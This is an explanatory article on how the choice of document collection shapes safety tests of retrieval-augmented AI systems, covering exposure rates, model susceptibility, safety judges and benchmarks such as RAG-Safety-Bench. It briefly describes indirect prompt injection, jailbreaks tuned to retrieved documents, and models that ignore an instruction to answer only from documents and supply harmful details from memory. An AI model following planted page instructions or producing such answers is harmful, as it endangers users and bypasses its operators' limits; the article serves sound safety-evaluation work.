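# Choosing the document collection for safety tests of retrieval-augmented AI systems

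## What the document collection does in a safety test

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search supplies a language model with documents before the model answers a question. Patrick Lewis and colleagues introduced the term in 2020. A model's training doesn't cover a client's files or yesterday's news, and RAG has become the default way to supply such information, according to *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026). Chatbots that search the web use RAG, as do office assistants that answer from a company's messages and shared files.

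A safety test of a retrieval-augmented system checks whether its answers could do harm. The tester needs questions, as for any language model, but also a collection, the set of documents the system can search (research papers usually call it a corpus). Two testers can put the same questions to the same model and get different scores because one used an encyclopedia as the collection and the other used the open web.

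### From document to answer

*Testing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems with Chunk Coverage* (Kim, Pasini and Tonella, 2026) gives a harmless example in which someone asks a financial assistant by what percentage a company's revenue rose from 2023 to 2024.

Before the question arrives, software splits the company's documents into short passages, or chunks. One chunk gives the 2023 revenue as $8 million, another gives the 2024 revenue as $10 million, and a third mentions that the headquarters are in Zurich. The simplest method cuts the text at a fixed length, which is fast but can separate a revenue figure from its year, so that neither chunk can answer a question about that year's revenue. An embedding model then turns each chunk into a vector, a long list of numbers, giving similar vectors to passages with similar meanings. A database stores the vectors as an index.

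The retriever is the component that ranks documents for a question and passes on the top few. When the question comes in, the retriever turns it into a vector too and looks for the closest chunks. (BM25, an older kind of retriever that is still common, scores chunks by the words they share with the question.) In the example, the retriever passes on three chunks, two with the revenue figures and the useless one about Zurich. The system pastes them into a prompt with the question and an instruction to answer only from the context. The model replies that revenue rose by 25%.

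The whole chain, with any filters along the way, is the pipeline. An, Zhang and Dredze (2025), in *RAG LLMs are Not Safer*, write it compactly. For a question $q$, the retriever picks the $k$ most relevant documents, $D_k = \{d_1, \dots, d_k\}$, and the model $G$ produces the response

$$r = G(i \oplus D_k \oplus q),$$

where $i$ is the instruction and $\oplus$ stands for the template that joins the pieces into one text. The collection itself does not appear in the formula. It affects the answer only through $D_k$, and $D_k$ is tiny. An and colleagues split English Wikipedia into 20,464,398 paragraphs and gave the model five of them for each of 5,592 questions. Even if no paragraph ever came up twice, the model would have seen 27,960 of them, or about 0.14% of the collection. What matters for a safety test is therefore less the size of a collection than what ranks near the top for the questions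 in the test. Kim and colleagues make the same point from the other side: if every question in a test retrieves the same three chunks out of a hundred, the test has exercised 3% of the collection, however good the answers look.

Many newer systems use a search agent, a language model that decides when and what to search and may search again after reading the first results. This gives it more chances to find a dangerous page, and more chances to find one that contradicts a false page. But Tang and colleagues observe that the agents in the systems they reviewed never choose which documents are available to retrieve. Whoever assembles the collection decides that in advance.

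### Judging the answer

In a safety test, a final step is added: a safety judge, which may be a person but is usually another language model, labels each answer safe or unsafe. An and colleagues used a single judge model, Llama Guard 2. Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, used three, from Meta, Google and the Allen Institute for AI, and counted an answer as unsafe when at least two of them flagged it. Judges define harm differently. Google's ShieldGemma checks for dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit text, while the Allen Institute's WildGuard also covers privacy and misinformation. An answer that disclosed somebody's medical history could easily pass ShieldGemma and fail WildGuard.

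A model may refuse because the request is dangerous or because the documents it retrieved do not contain the answer, and a judge will probably call both responses safe. Indira Saravanan and Fraser argue for counting these refusals separately, since only the first kind reflects an unwillingness to help with harm. A tester who counts them together can get an excellent safety score from a collection that has nothing relevant in it.

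An unsafe answer is ambiguous too, because the model may have taken the harmful part from a document or from its own memory. The usual check is a no-retrieval baseline, in which the same model answers the same questions without documents. An and colleagues made this comparison and found that retrieval can make a model less safe, so a model that scores well without documents may still be unsafe with them. The comparison is imperfect because removing the documents also means changing the prompt, since an instruction to answer only from the documents makes no sense when there are none.

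### Three failures, three kinds of document

A pipeline can fail in several ways, and a collection that brings out one failure may be useless for another.

In the most familiar failure, a user asks for help with something harmful and gets it. To test for this, the collection needs material on the subjects of the harmful questions. Indira Saravanan and Fraser distinguish answer-bearing documents (they call them oracle documents), which contain the answer to a harmful question, from on-topic documents, which cover the same subject without giving the answer. The model only has to repeat the text of an answer-bearing document, whereas with on-topic documents it has to get the harmful detail from memory or by misusing innocent information. The researchers also include a third condition with random, harmless documents to see whether a longer prompt has an effect by itself. All of these documents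 can be accurate and written without malice. Theirs come from Wikipedia, and an answer-bearing article is dangerous because it is accurate.

In the next case, the user's question is harmless and a document causes the harm. *SafeSearch* (Dong, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a developer who used code that ChatGPT had taken from an unreliable GitHub page, which exposed a private key and lost the developer about $2,500. A page can do damage through false statements, slanted facts or advertising. It can also contain an instruction that the model follows as if it came from the user, which researchers call indirect prompt injection. A test for these failures needs good pages alongside the bad ones, partly to show whether the system notices when they disagree. Dong and colleagues set their scenarios after the end of the models' training because they considered one long-outdated page among several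 current ones an unrealistic threat. A collection of answers to harmful questions would be of little use in this test because the user's questions are harmless.

The remaining failure is disclosure. In *SoK*, a review of 72 papers on privacy in RAG, Bodea, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2026) distinguish private information, such as a person's medical history, from confidential information, such as a company's internal projects, which parties share on the understanding that it stays secret. They treat both as matters of privacy. Either kind can leak from the stored collection, the retrieved chunks, or other users' inputs. A test therefore needs records that the person asking has no right to see, and a rule for who may see what. Without such records, even a perfect privacy score would not show that a system prevents these leaks. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left privacy out of their benchmark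 because it uses Wikipedia, which is public and which they assume contains nothing private.

Disclosure also falls outside what people usually mean by dangerous documents. Hazardous text itself gives substantial help with harm or states a dangerous falsehood, and a list of salaries does neither. Whether the list is safe to show depends entirely on who is asking, so filtering a collection for hazardous text will not remove it.

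### The four options

Testers can choose among four kinds of collection. A curated collection contains documents that someone selected or wrote for the test, often to match each question. A frozen web collection is a stored copy of web pages that stays the same across tests. In live search, the system sends its queries to a working search engine during the test. An enterprise-style collection contains real or simulated internal company documents, such as messages, tickets and shared files.

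| Option | Realism | Repeatability | Hazardous text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curated collection | Often smaller and tidier than what people really search | High | As much as the tester puts in |
| Frozen web collection | Real pages, which grow older; the search tool is usually a substitute | High, if the tester also keeps the index and retriever fixed | Whatever the original crawl and its filters left in |
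| Live search | Current pages and a working search engine | Low, because pages and rankings change | Unknown beforehand, and different from day to day |
| Enterprise-style collection | Close to office use in form; simulated versions are more uniform | High for a published simulation; outsiders can rarely repeat a test on real files | Probably little unless the tester adds it; private material matters more |

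Researchers disagree mostly about whether to use live search. *Do Data Agents Need Semantic Metadata?* (2026), a study of agents that look for datasets, deliberately sends its queries to Google because fixed collections go stale and are tidier than the real web. *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) instead uses a fixed, curated collection, because a changing and opaque search service makes comparisons unfair and obscures how much the retriever contributed. In *CMASS*, Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026) object to live search too, because an agent's score can change when the agent has not. They also see a weakness in small collections built around the test questions, which are a poor test of how an agent copes with a larger and less convenient body of text. Their own frozen collection has 553 million documents, roughly 5,500 times as many as BrowseComp-Plus, and was assembled without reference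 to the questions.

None of these papers involved choosing a collection for a safety test, but the same trade-off applies. Testers need the documents to stay the same if they want to know whether a new safety filter helped, but they need up-to-date documents if they want to know what users will encounter this week. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) suggests treating live access, a fixed snapshot and a series of dated snapshots as separate test conditions, each supporting its own claim. That seems right, and it makes the question of which is best somewhat less contentious.

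Outsiders seldom get to see company documents. In *EnterpriseRAG-Bench*, Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues (2026) therefore invented a company and generated about 500,000 documents for it, roughly four-fifths of them chat messages and emails. They then deliberately moved files to the wrong folders and added near-copies with altered facts.

The options overlap. An and colleagues used a complete copy of Wikipedia, which is frozen and was not written for a test, but is probably much safer than a random sample of websites. Dong and colleagues mix live results with a page they generated themselves.

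### What "realistic" can mean

Testers often defend a document collection by calling it realistic. The word has at least three meanings in this setting, so people can argue about whether a collection is realistic without noticing that they mean different things.

Realism can mean that the documents resemble those the system searches when real people use it. *A Framework for Generating Valid Context-Specific Benchmarks through Expert Guidance* (2026) separates realism of content from realism of style, because a test item can be right in substance and implausible in manner, or the reverse. The distinction is about test items in general but fits generated documents well. For example, a model can write an email that sounds real but describes a project no company would run. Sun and colleagues worked on both kinds of realism, with documents that use codenames and in-house jargon and refer to the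 same people, meetings and decisions.

Realism can also mean that hazards turn up as often as they do in deployment. A collection of authentic pages can be very unrealistic in this sense if the tester picked them because they were dangerous. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) argues that when test prompts do not follow the same distribution as real use, finding no harm in the test supports no conclusion about deployment without a further assumption linking the two. The same holds for documents. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI draw their test cases at random from real conversations when they want to predict how often a model will misbehave. They do not recommend this for every purpose. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations will probably not show up in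 a sample of one million, so a tester looking for rare disasters has good reason to give up realistic frequencies and fill the test with hard cases.

The third meaning concerns the search tool. A deployed product has its own way of ranking results, limiting their number and shortening pages, and each of these affects which hazards reach the model. Dong and colleagues, for instance, gave their agents the top five results by default and cut each page to 2,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Williams and colleagues treat unrepresentative conversations and tools that behave differently from the real ones as separate sources of error. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) similarly separates the realism of a task from the realism of its environment, and tests the second by taking tasks from real transcripts and rebuilding the environment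 around them.

A collection can have any one of these kinds of realism without the others. RAG-Safety-Bench uses real Wikipedia text but gives the documents directly to the model, without a search tool, and the researchers decide how often a document containing the answer appears. CMASS searches an enormous body of text that nobody selected with the questions in mind, but with a BM25 server rather than a commercial search engine. SafeSearch comes close to real use in its search results, which are live except for one deliberately unreliable page in each attack test. Dong and colleagues say that their failure rate describes how agents handle such a page in a controlled simulation, and that it does not estimate how often deployed systems fail.

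## Calculating how retrieved documents contribute to the safety score

The safety score of a retrieval-augmented system depends on how often the retriever gives the model a hazardous document, and on how often the model answers unsafely with and without one. The exposure rate is the share of test questions for which the model receives at least one hazardous document. Susceptibility is the share of answers that are unsafe when the model has a given kind of document. Exposure depends largely on the collection and susceptibility largely on the model, so a tester who knows both can estimate how the same model would score on a different collection. An and colleagues published enough data to try this.

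### The Wikipedia experiment

The researchers tested eleven models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, four Llama models from Meta, two versions of Mistral-7B, Phi-3-Medium, Gemma-7B, and Zephyr, a variant of Mistral without its safety training. All date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are a poor guide to current products, but the method for breaking down a score does not depend on the models' age.

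The 5,592 harmful questions came from nine existing datasets and covered 16 categories of risk. The copy of Wikipedia was from June 2024 and left out personal information. The researchers joined short paragraphs until each document had at least 1,000 characters. BM25 picked five documents for each question, and each model answered from its own knowledge, from the documents alone, and from both together. The two versions with documents produced nearly the same share of unsafe answers, so most of the paper's results come from the documents-only version.

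Eight of the eleven models gave markedly more unsafe answers with documents than without. Llama-3-8B's share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%, and the number of risk categories with unsafe answers rose from seven to all 16. Zephyr hardly changed because it was already very unsafe, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave few unsafe answers in any condition.

Only 5.3% of the retrieved sets of five documents contained a harmful answer to the question. Most of those concerned malware, since an encyclopedia's account of a famous virus can partly answer a request for a new one. The other sets were safe, but Llama-3-8B gave 81.8% of its unsafe answers with safe sets. When An and colleagues read a sample of these cases, they found that the model sometimes used harmless information for a harmful purpose. For example, it used an article on why people deny climate change, and how to answer them, to write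 a misleading speech denying climate change. In other cases the model added harmful details from memory, although it was instructed to use only the documents.

### Splitting the score in two

Suppose a test has $N$ questions and an exposure rate of $h$. Then $hN$ questions come with at least one hazardous document and $(1-h)N$ come with none. If the model answers unsafely in a share $s_{\text{haz}}$ of the first group and $s_{\text{safe}}$ of the second, it gives $(1-h)N s_{\text{safe}} + hN s_{\text{haz}}$ unsafe answers in all. Dividing by $N$ gives the overall unsafe rate:

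$$U = (1-h)\,s_{\text{safe}} + h\,s_{\text{haz}}$$

Within a single test, this equation is true by definition. It becomes a prediction, which can be wrong, when someone combines the two susceptibilities from one collection with the exposure rate from another.

For Llama-3-8B, An and colleagues report unsafe rates of 7.9% with safe documents and 31.5% with hazardous ones. With Wikipedia's exposure rate of 5.3%, the formula gives 0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% ≈ 9.2%, which matches the measured score. Each additional ten percentage points of exposure would raise the unsafe rate by about 2.4 points, so a more dangerous collection would produce an unsafe rate of 12.6% at 20% exposure and 19.7% at 50%.

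As exposure rises, the share of unsafe answers that comes from hazardous sets changes more than the total does. Hazardous sets account for 18% of unsafe answers on Wikipedia, but they would account for half at 20% exposure and four-fifths at 50%. This affects what a tester would conclude about a filter that removes hazardous documents. On Wikipedia, even a perfect filter would only lower Llama-3-8B's rate of unsafe answers from 9.2% to 7.9%, and the tester might well decide that filtering isn't worthwhile. At 50% exposure, the same filter would lower the rate from 19.7% to 7.9%.

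The next table applies the formula to six of the models. The columns for 0% and 100% exposure show the susceptibilities that An and colleagues measured, and the columns between them show values calculated from those measurements.

| Model | 0% exposure | 5.3% (Wikipedia) | 20% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7% | 1.0% | 1.9% | 3.8% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 2.2% | 2.9% | 4.9% | 9.1% | 15.9% |
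| Llama-2-70B | 2.7% | 3.2% | 4.4% | 7.0% | 11.2% |
| Llama-3-70B | 6.9% | 8.4% | 12.4% | 20.8% | 34.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 7.9% | 9.2% | 12.6% | 19.7% | 31.5% |
| GPT-4o | 11.4% | 12.8% | 16.8% | 24.9% | 38.3% |

### When exposure changes the ranking

Someone choosing between two models may care more about which is safer than about their exact scores, and the collection can affect that ranking too. If one model does better with safe documents and the other does better with hazardous ones, their safety ranking reverses at some exposure rate.

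Gemma-7B and Llama-2-70B are such a pair. Gemma has the lower unsafe rate with safe documents (2.2% against 2.7%) but the higher one with hazardous documents (15.9% against 11.2%). Setting the two totals equal gives $h = 0.5/5.2$, or about 9.6%. Gemma looks safer when the exposure rate is below this value, and Llama-2-70B looks safer when it is above. An and colleagues did not vary the exposure rate, so this crossing point is calculated from their table, not observed.

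The crossing is also sensitive to small differences in the results. On Wikipedia, Gemma and Llama-2-70B are about 0.2 points apart before rounding, or a dozen questions out of 5,592. The figures with hazardous documents are based on roughly 296 questions, to which Gemma gave about 47 unsafe answers and Llama-2-70B about 33. Rounding in the published percentages alone could put the crossing anywhere between 7.7% and 11.5%.

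Gemma's good safety score came partly from poor reading comprehension. An and colleagues gave the models 445 harmless questions along with documents that contained the answers. Gemma answered 42.5% correctly and refused 22.2%, often because it failed to recognize that the documents were relevant. Every other model answered at least 63% correctly and refused at most 5%. A version of Gemma with better comprehension might have lost its lead even with the same document collection.

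The two Llama-3 models, which don't have this problem, also switch rank. The 70B model is safer on Wikipedia, but the 8B model would be safer above an exposure rate of about 24%. The gap between them is also small.

Indira Saravanan and Fraser saw a larger change in an actual experiment. Qwen-2.5-7B was the third safest of their five models without documents and the least safe with documents that contained the answer. An and colleagues had concluded that the safest model without retrieval will probably be the safest with it. This held in the newer test, where Phi-4-14B was the safest in both conditions, but Qwen's rank without documents did not predict its rank with them.

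### What sets the exposure rate

Exposure depends partly on density, the proportion of hazardous documents in the collection, but the two can differ widely. *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (Yu, Kim and Kim, 2026) studies a collection in which 67% of the available pages were AI-generated text in the style of pages written to rank well in search engines. These pages made up more than 80% of what the search exposed. Text written to be found will be over-represented near the top of the results. The same should apply to a hazardous page whose author wants readers, but probably not to a dangerous paragraph deep in a technical manual.

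The choice of retriever also affects how much harmful content a test retrieves. When Yu and colleagues used deliberately harmful pages instead, BM25 exposed about 19% of the harmful content, and rankers built on language models exposed less. A tester who replaces a product's ranker with BM25 may therefore find more hazardous text than the product's users would. An and colleagues used only BM25 and left other retrievers for future work.

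Passing on more documents can only raise exposure, because the top ten always include the top five. If each document had the same independent chance $p$ of being hazardous, the exposure rate for $k$ documents would be

$$h = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

Wikipedia's exposure rate of 5.3% with five documents corresponds to a $p$ of about 1.1%. With the same $p$, the exposure rate would be 10.3% for ten documents and 19.6% for twenty. The real increase would probably be smaller because hazardous documents cluster around certain questions, such as those about malware, so many of the extra ones would be retrieved for questions that already have one. The number of documents also affects susceptibility. An and colleagues found that even one document could change a model's behavior significantly and that more documents tended to make it worse, although nearly all the documents were safe.

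The wording of the questions also affects which documents are retrieved. With BM25, a question in slang can fail to retrieve an article written in technical terms that an embedding-based retriever might find. An and colleagues saw a similar effect when they tested jailbreaks, which are text added to a prompt to get around a model's safety training. They developed the jailbreaks against one set of retrieved documents, but when they searched with the altered questions, the retriever returned different documents and the attacks worked less often. Rephrasing a test's questions, or letting a search agent write its own queries, is therefore likely to change the exposure rate.

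### Collection size

Research on search engines suggests that a random tenth of a collection would have a different exposure rate from the whole, even though the density is the same. *Scaling Up the TREC Collection* (Hawking, Thistlewaite and Harman, 1999) compared a collection of 7.5 million documents with a 10% sample of it. Seven research groups ran the same 50 search topics on both, and assessors judged whether the top 20 results were relevant. For every group, the share of relevant results was higher with the full collection, by 28% to 61%. One system averaged 6.4 relevant results out of 20 with the sample and 10.3 with the full collection.

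One explanation that Hawking and colleagues discuss for why larger collections yield a higher share of relevant results is that they offer more close matches for the same number of places. Suppose the full collection were ten copies of the sample. The top 20 results would be ten copies each of the sample's top two documents, which are usually more relevant than the eighteen ranked below them. Real documents are not copies, but a larger collection has a similar effect. A later mathematical analysis, *On Retrieval Properties of Samples of Large Collections*, found that the share of relevant results typically rises with collection size, with exceptions that depend on how the retriever's scores are distributed.

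These studies measured whether retrieved documents were relevant, but not whether they were dangerous. If the documents that answer harmful questions are also the closest matches to them, exposure should rise as the collection grows, even if the density of such documents stays constant. If the closest matches are instead histories, news reports and warnings, the added documents could push the hazardous ones out of the top five. The effect probably varies by subject.

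Collection size has a different effect when the number of hazardous documents stays fixed, such as when a tester plants 100 of them and adds harmless filler. *Bridging the Training-Inference Gap for Dense Phrase Retrieval* (2022) describes building a similar collection without hazardous documents, by starting with passages that answer a set of questions and adding random passages from a larger collection. The right passage generally gets harder to find as filler is added. In a safety test, exposure would fall and the system would look safer, even though the model and the planted documents were the same.

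Filler affects retrievers differently. When *BrowseComp-Plus* added a large set of educational web pages to its roughly 100,000 documents, two embedding-based retrievers scored worse and BM25 scored better. The paper suggests that BM25 benefits because a larger collection gives it a better estimate of how rare each word is. Part of the other retrievers' decline may be an artifact, since nobody had judged the new pages and the scoring counted them all as irrelevant. A safety test would make the equivalent mistake if it counted only the planted documents as hazardous and assumed that all the filler was safe, which would make the exposure rate too low.

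*The Curse of Dense Low-Dimensional Information Retrieval for Large Index Sizes* (2020) shows that embedding-based retrievers return more false matches, including strings of random letters, as an index grows, and warns that results from small indexes do not transfer to large ones. The best number of documents to pass on also depends on the collection's size. In *Adaptive Document Retrieval for Deep Question Answering* (2018), a system that used only the top document did slightly better than the others on small collections but came last on the full one, where ten documents worked best.

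Testers often cannot index a billion pages and have to work with a sample. One way to build it is to keep the documents that matter and fill up the rest at random. *Corpus Subsampling* (Fröbe, Parry and colleagues, 2025) tested this method on four standard collections and found that it greatly exaggerated how well retrievers worked, with scores up to 0.53 too high on a scale from 0 to 1. Random documents are too easy to tell apart from relevant ones. In a safety test, hazardous documents would therefore reach the top too easily, and the exposure rate would be too high.

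Fröbe and colleagues got much better results by keeping every document that at least one of a varied group of search systems ranked in its top 100. This reduced a billion web pages to about 77,000, with scores statistically indistinguishable from those on the full collection. The method keeps the near misses that compete with the relevant documents. It looks well suited to safety tests, since a tester could pool the top results for each harmful question from several retrievers. However, the experiments did not involve harmful questions.

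A random sample can give misleading results even without planted documents or chosen competitors. *GenTREC* (2025) describes 100 random samples of a news and government collection, each less than a fifth of its size. The researchers ranked the same search systems on each sample and on the full collection, then compared the rankings using a statistic that equals 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Agreement averaged 0.91 on one measure of search quality but only 0.23 on another.

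The beginning of a web crawl is not a random sample. Fetterly, Craswell and Vinay found in *Measuring the Search Effectiveness of a Breadth-First Crawl* that the pages a crawler reaches early have different characteristics from those it reaches later, and that search quality began to level off early in the crawl. A tester who takes the first ten million pages should not expect to measure the exposure rate of the whole web.

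### Whether susceptibility carries over

A model's rate of unsafe answers varies between collections, both when the retrieved documents are safe and when they are hazardous. The projections for 20% and 50% exposure assume that both rates stay constant.

An and colleagues' safe documents include everything without a harmful answer in it, whether or not it is on the subject of the question. Indira Saravanan and Fraser tested on-topic and random documents separately, and all five of their models gave the fewest unsafe answers with random ones. Qwen-2.5-7B gave the correct answer to 82.9% of harmful questions with an answer-bearing document, 17.3% with on-topic documents and 2.3% with random ones. These figures measure accuracy; the rates of judged harm were lower. At an exposure rate of 5%, Qwen would give the harmful answer to about 20.6% of questions if all the other questions got on-topic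 documents, and about 6.3% if they all got random ones. A small collection with little on the subjects of the questions can therefore make a model look safe even when the exposure rate is realistic.

A retrieved page can make a model's answer less safe even when the page argues against the harmful request. In *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) collected 1,405 real web pages related to 320 harmful requests and graded each page from strongly opposed to directly enabling. They gave the pages to eight open models and scored the answers from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance). The average score was 1.80 without a page, 1.72 with pages on unrelated subjects, 2.25 with an opposing page and 2.91 with an enabling one. The researchers think that a relevant page focuses the model on the subject, and the model then supplies the harmful details from memory. In support of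 this, they found that the details were often missing from the page, and that the models refused again when the researchers masked the words specific to the subject.

This seems to conflict with the results of Indira Saravanan and Fraser, in which on-topic documents left three of five models at about their baseline or below it. But the results mostly agree for the three models that both teams tested. Gemma-3-12B did not get worse in either study. Llama-3.1-8B did not get worse in the first, and its score rose only slightly, and not reliably, in the second. Qwen-2.5-7B got clearly worse in both, going from 1.97 to 2.90 with opposing pages. The effect of safe but relevant documents therefore appears to vary greatly between models. Among the commercial models tested by Nawal and colleagues, opposing pages changed the scores of GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet by less than 0.1 points and that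 of Gemini 2.5 Flash by 0.61.

Another weakness is that the rate for hazardous documents comes from different questions. Most of An and colleagues' hazardous sets were about malware, one of the three categories in which Llama-3-8B was most vulnerable even without documents. The questions may therefore explain some of the gap between 7.9% and 31.5%. They probably don't explain all of it, because in tests with documents fixed for each question, answer-bearing documents still produced the most unsafe answers from every model. But 31.5% could be quite wrong for a collection whose hazardous documents are about fraud or drugs.

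Susceptibility also depends on how the model gets the documents. Using the same pages, Nawal and colleagues measured an average of 2.66 when the model fetched the page in response to the harmful request, 2.47 when the page was already in the prompt, and 2.44 when the model fetched it before seeing the request. A rate measured in a simple RAG pipeline may therefore be too low for a search agent. The formula can still estimate how sensitive a score is to exposure, but testers should remeasure the susceptibilities if they move to a very different collection or pipeline.

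### Documents with the wrong label

The calculation also requires deciding which documents are hazardous. An and colleagues used Llama Guard 2, which was built mainly to judge models' answers, and found that it often flagged safe documents as hazardous. They added Llama-3-70B as a second judge, counted a document as hazardous only if both flagged it, and then checked the flagged documents by hand. This removes false alarms, but hazardous documents that either judge missed stayed in the safe group, so the true exposure rate may well be above 5.3%.

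Nawal and colleagues give some idea of how much such judges miss. When they gave the next version, Llama Guard 3, their web pages without the requests, it flagged only 39.4% of the directly enabling ones. It flagged 86.1% of all pairs of request and page when the harmful request was included, but only 35.0% when the researchers kept the same pages and replaced the request with a neutral one. Its verdicts therefore depended more on the request than on the page. An and colleagues included the questions in what they gave their judges, so their detection rate was probably higher than 39.4%, but some of what the judges detected was just the harmful question.

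If the labeling caught only 39.4% of the hazardous sets, and the missed ones affected Llama-3-8B in the same way as the others, the formula gives a true exposure rate of about 13.5% and an unsafe rate with truly safe documents of 5.7% instead of 7.9%. Missed sets could explain the whole increase over the 0.3% baseline only if the true exposure rate were about 28%, which would mean the judges missed more than four out of five hazardous sets. That seems unlikely, because a sample was checked manually. An and colleagues' finding that safe documents can lead to unsafe answers probably holds, though the effect may be smaller than they reported.

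Errors in judging the answers also matter. An and colleagues found that Llama Guard 2 and another judge agreed 85% of the time, which is much too low to settle a difference of 0.2 points between two models. Disagreement also varies by subject. In Indira Saravanan and Fraser's test, Llama Guard 3 flagged 24.0% of the answers about cyberattacks, while ShieldGemma flagged 4.2% of the same answers. Since most of the hazardous sets from Wikipedia were about malware, a tester who used ShieldGemma might have found that exposure to hazardous documents made much less difference.

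## Collections curated or generated for the test

A tester who selects or writes every document knows in advance which ones are hazardous and which questions they answer, so does not have to sort thousands of search results afterwards with an unreliable judge. But the test does not measure the exposure rate, because the tester sets it.

### From a list of harms to 346 questions

Indira Saravanan and Fraser published their prompts and counts for RAG-Safety-Bench, so readers can follow how they made the collection. They adapted the list of hazards that MLCommons, an industry consortium, uses for its safety benchmark into 20 subcategories ranging from fraud to chemical weapons. For each subcategory, they looked for Wikipedia articles likely to contain harmful detail.

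Claude Sonnet 4.5 then read the articles and decided whether each contained concrete information, such as techniques, materials or quantities, that could help someone cause harm. Discussing a dangerous subject was not enough to qualify, and Claude had instructions to reject doubtful cases. For each article that qualified, Claude wrote questions that a malicious user who hadn't seen the article might type, copied the passages that answered them, and summarized what an unsafe answer would contain.

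This produced 987 questions. The published results all come from a balanced version of 346 questions, with at most 20 per subcategory. Each model answers every question four times: with no documents, with one article that contains the answer, with usually three on-topic articles, and with usually three random articles on harmless subjects such as birds and gardening.

Another model, GPT-4.1-mini, checked the exact text that the tested models would see. The researchers kept a question only if GPT-4.1-mini found at least part of the answer in the answer-bearing article and none of it in the on-topic articles. Each question's answer-bearing article answers it fully in 200 of the 346 cases and partially in the other 146, which means many "answer-bearing" articles would give a malicious user only some of what they wanted.

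The conditions also differ in length. In one published example, a question about an incendiary weapon, the article containing the answer has 9,217 characters. The three on-topic articles total 33,864 characters and the three random ones total 8,261, including a 32-character stub. Indira Saravanan and Fraser conclude from the random condition that a long prompt alone does not make models unsafe. Their case would be stronger if the random articles were as long as the on-topic ones. But this doesn't weaken their main result, since the condition with a single article is the most dangerous.

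### Correct answers and harmful answers

The researchers tested five open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They left out commercial models because the questions would have violated the providers' terms of service.

Claude Opus 4.7 compared each answer with the summary of the expected unsafe answer and marked it correct if it conveyed the same specific content. Two people checked 100 of these verdicts and agreed with 95% and 96% of them. The table gives the share of harmful questions that each model answered correctly.

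| Model | No documents | Answer-bearing | On-topic | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |

All the models gave the answer more often when it was in their input, from about three times as often for Gemma to more than six times for Llama. On-topic articles lowered the rate for three models and raised it slightly for Phi and Qwen. Random articles lowered it for all the models.

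Accuracy is an imperfect measure of harm, though. The expected answer comes from the article that the model reads in the answer-bearing condition, so an answer given without documents counts as wrong if it names a different dangerous substance. The first column may therefore understate how much harmful information the models supply from memory, and some of the rise in the second column is just reading comprehension. The safety judges also did not flag some correct answers. Many of these described historical events or nonviolent crimes, and the researchers think the judges probably should have flagged them. In others, the model explained the technique but added that this was for educational purposes only.

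The rates of judged harm followed much the same pattern, except for Qwen in the on-topic condition. Its accuracy there was only 1.4 points above its baseline, but its rate of judged harm was clearly higher, which suggests that many of its harmful answers came from memory and did not match the article's. In one case, Qwen refused a question about a chemical weapon when it had no documents. Given on-topic articles, it said they lacked the requested details but then listed considerations for carrying out the task. Given random articles, it said only that the details were missing.

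All five models answered at least 82% of a set of harmless questions correctly when given the right document. Poor reading therefore can't explain a good safety score here, although it partly explained Gemma-7B's in An and colleagues' experiment. The models that did best on harmless questions tended to give fewer correct answers to harmful ones (a correlation of −0.70), but five models are too few to support a firm conclusion.

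### Refusals that come from the collection

Gemma gives over 90% fewer harmful answers in the last column than in the first, but retrieval itself may not be the reason. The prompt in all three document conditions tells the model to answer only from the documents, and articles about birds don't explain how to hurt people, so a model that follows the instruction will decline. It might well help the same user if the collection included an article with the relevant information.

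Indira Saravanan and Fraser therefore looked at why the models refused. Of the 6,920 responses, 4,065 first appeared to be refusals, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 sorted these by whether the reason was a harmful request, missing information, or something else. Refusals for missing information generally became more common with on-topic articles and more common still with random ones. For example, one question asked about a violent method described in a particular book. Without documents, Phi-4 declined to discuss harmful activities and suggested seeking help. With random articles, it replied that the documents were about gardening and did not mention the book. Both replies are safe, but the model objected to the request only in the first.

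These labels are rough. The two human annotators agreed with each other on 92% of a sample but with Claude on only 84% and 85%. In nearly all the disagreements, the humans thought the response wasn't a refusal, because the model apologized for having no relevant document and then answered the question. A reply can also give both reasons, as when Gemma told one user that the documents lacked the information and that the subject was against ethical guidelines, but the scheme allowed only one label. The counts are good evidence of the direction of the effect, but not of its exact size.

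A refusal is much easier to interpret in the answer-bearing condition, where the model has at least part of the answer. Testers who use other collections could check how many of their harmful questions the collection can answer and report the safety score for those questions separately.

### How Wikipedia limits the test

Besides privacy, the benchmark leaves out three categories of harm. It excludes intellectual property because Wikipedia forbids users to upload copyrighted material without permission. It also excludes requests to write harmful content, which don't fit a test of question answering, and specialized advice, such as medical or legal advice, because whether it is harmful depends heavily on the context. A system could therefore do well on the benchmark and still reproduce a copyrighted book or give a patient dangerous instructions.

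Coverage of the remaining harms is also uneven. The full version has 304 questions about explosives and 135 about cyberattacks, but only 8 about biological weapons and 7 about radiological weapons. These numbers reflect how much usable detail Claude found in Wikipedia, not how often people ask such questions or how bad the consequences would be.

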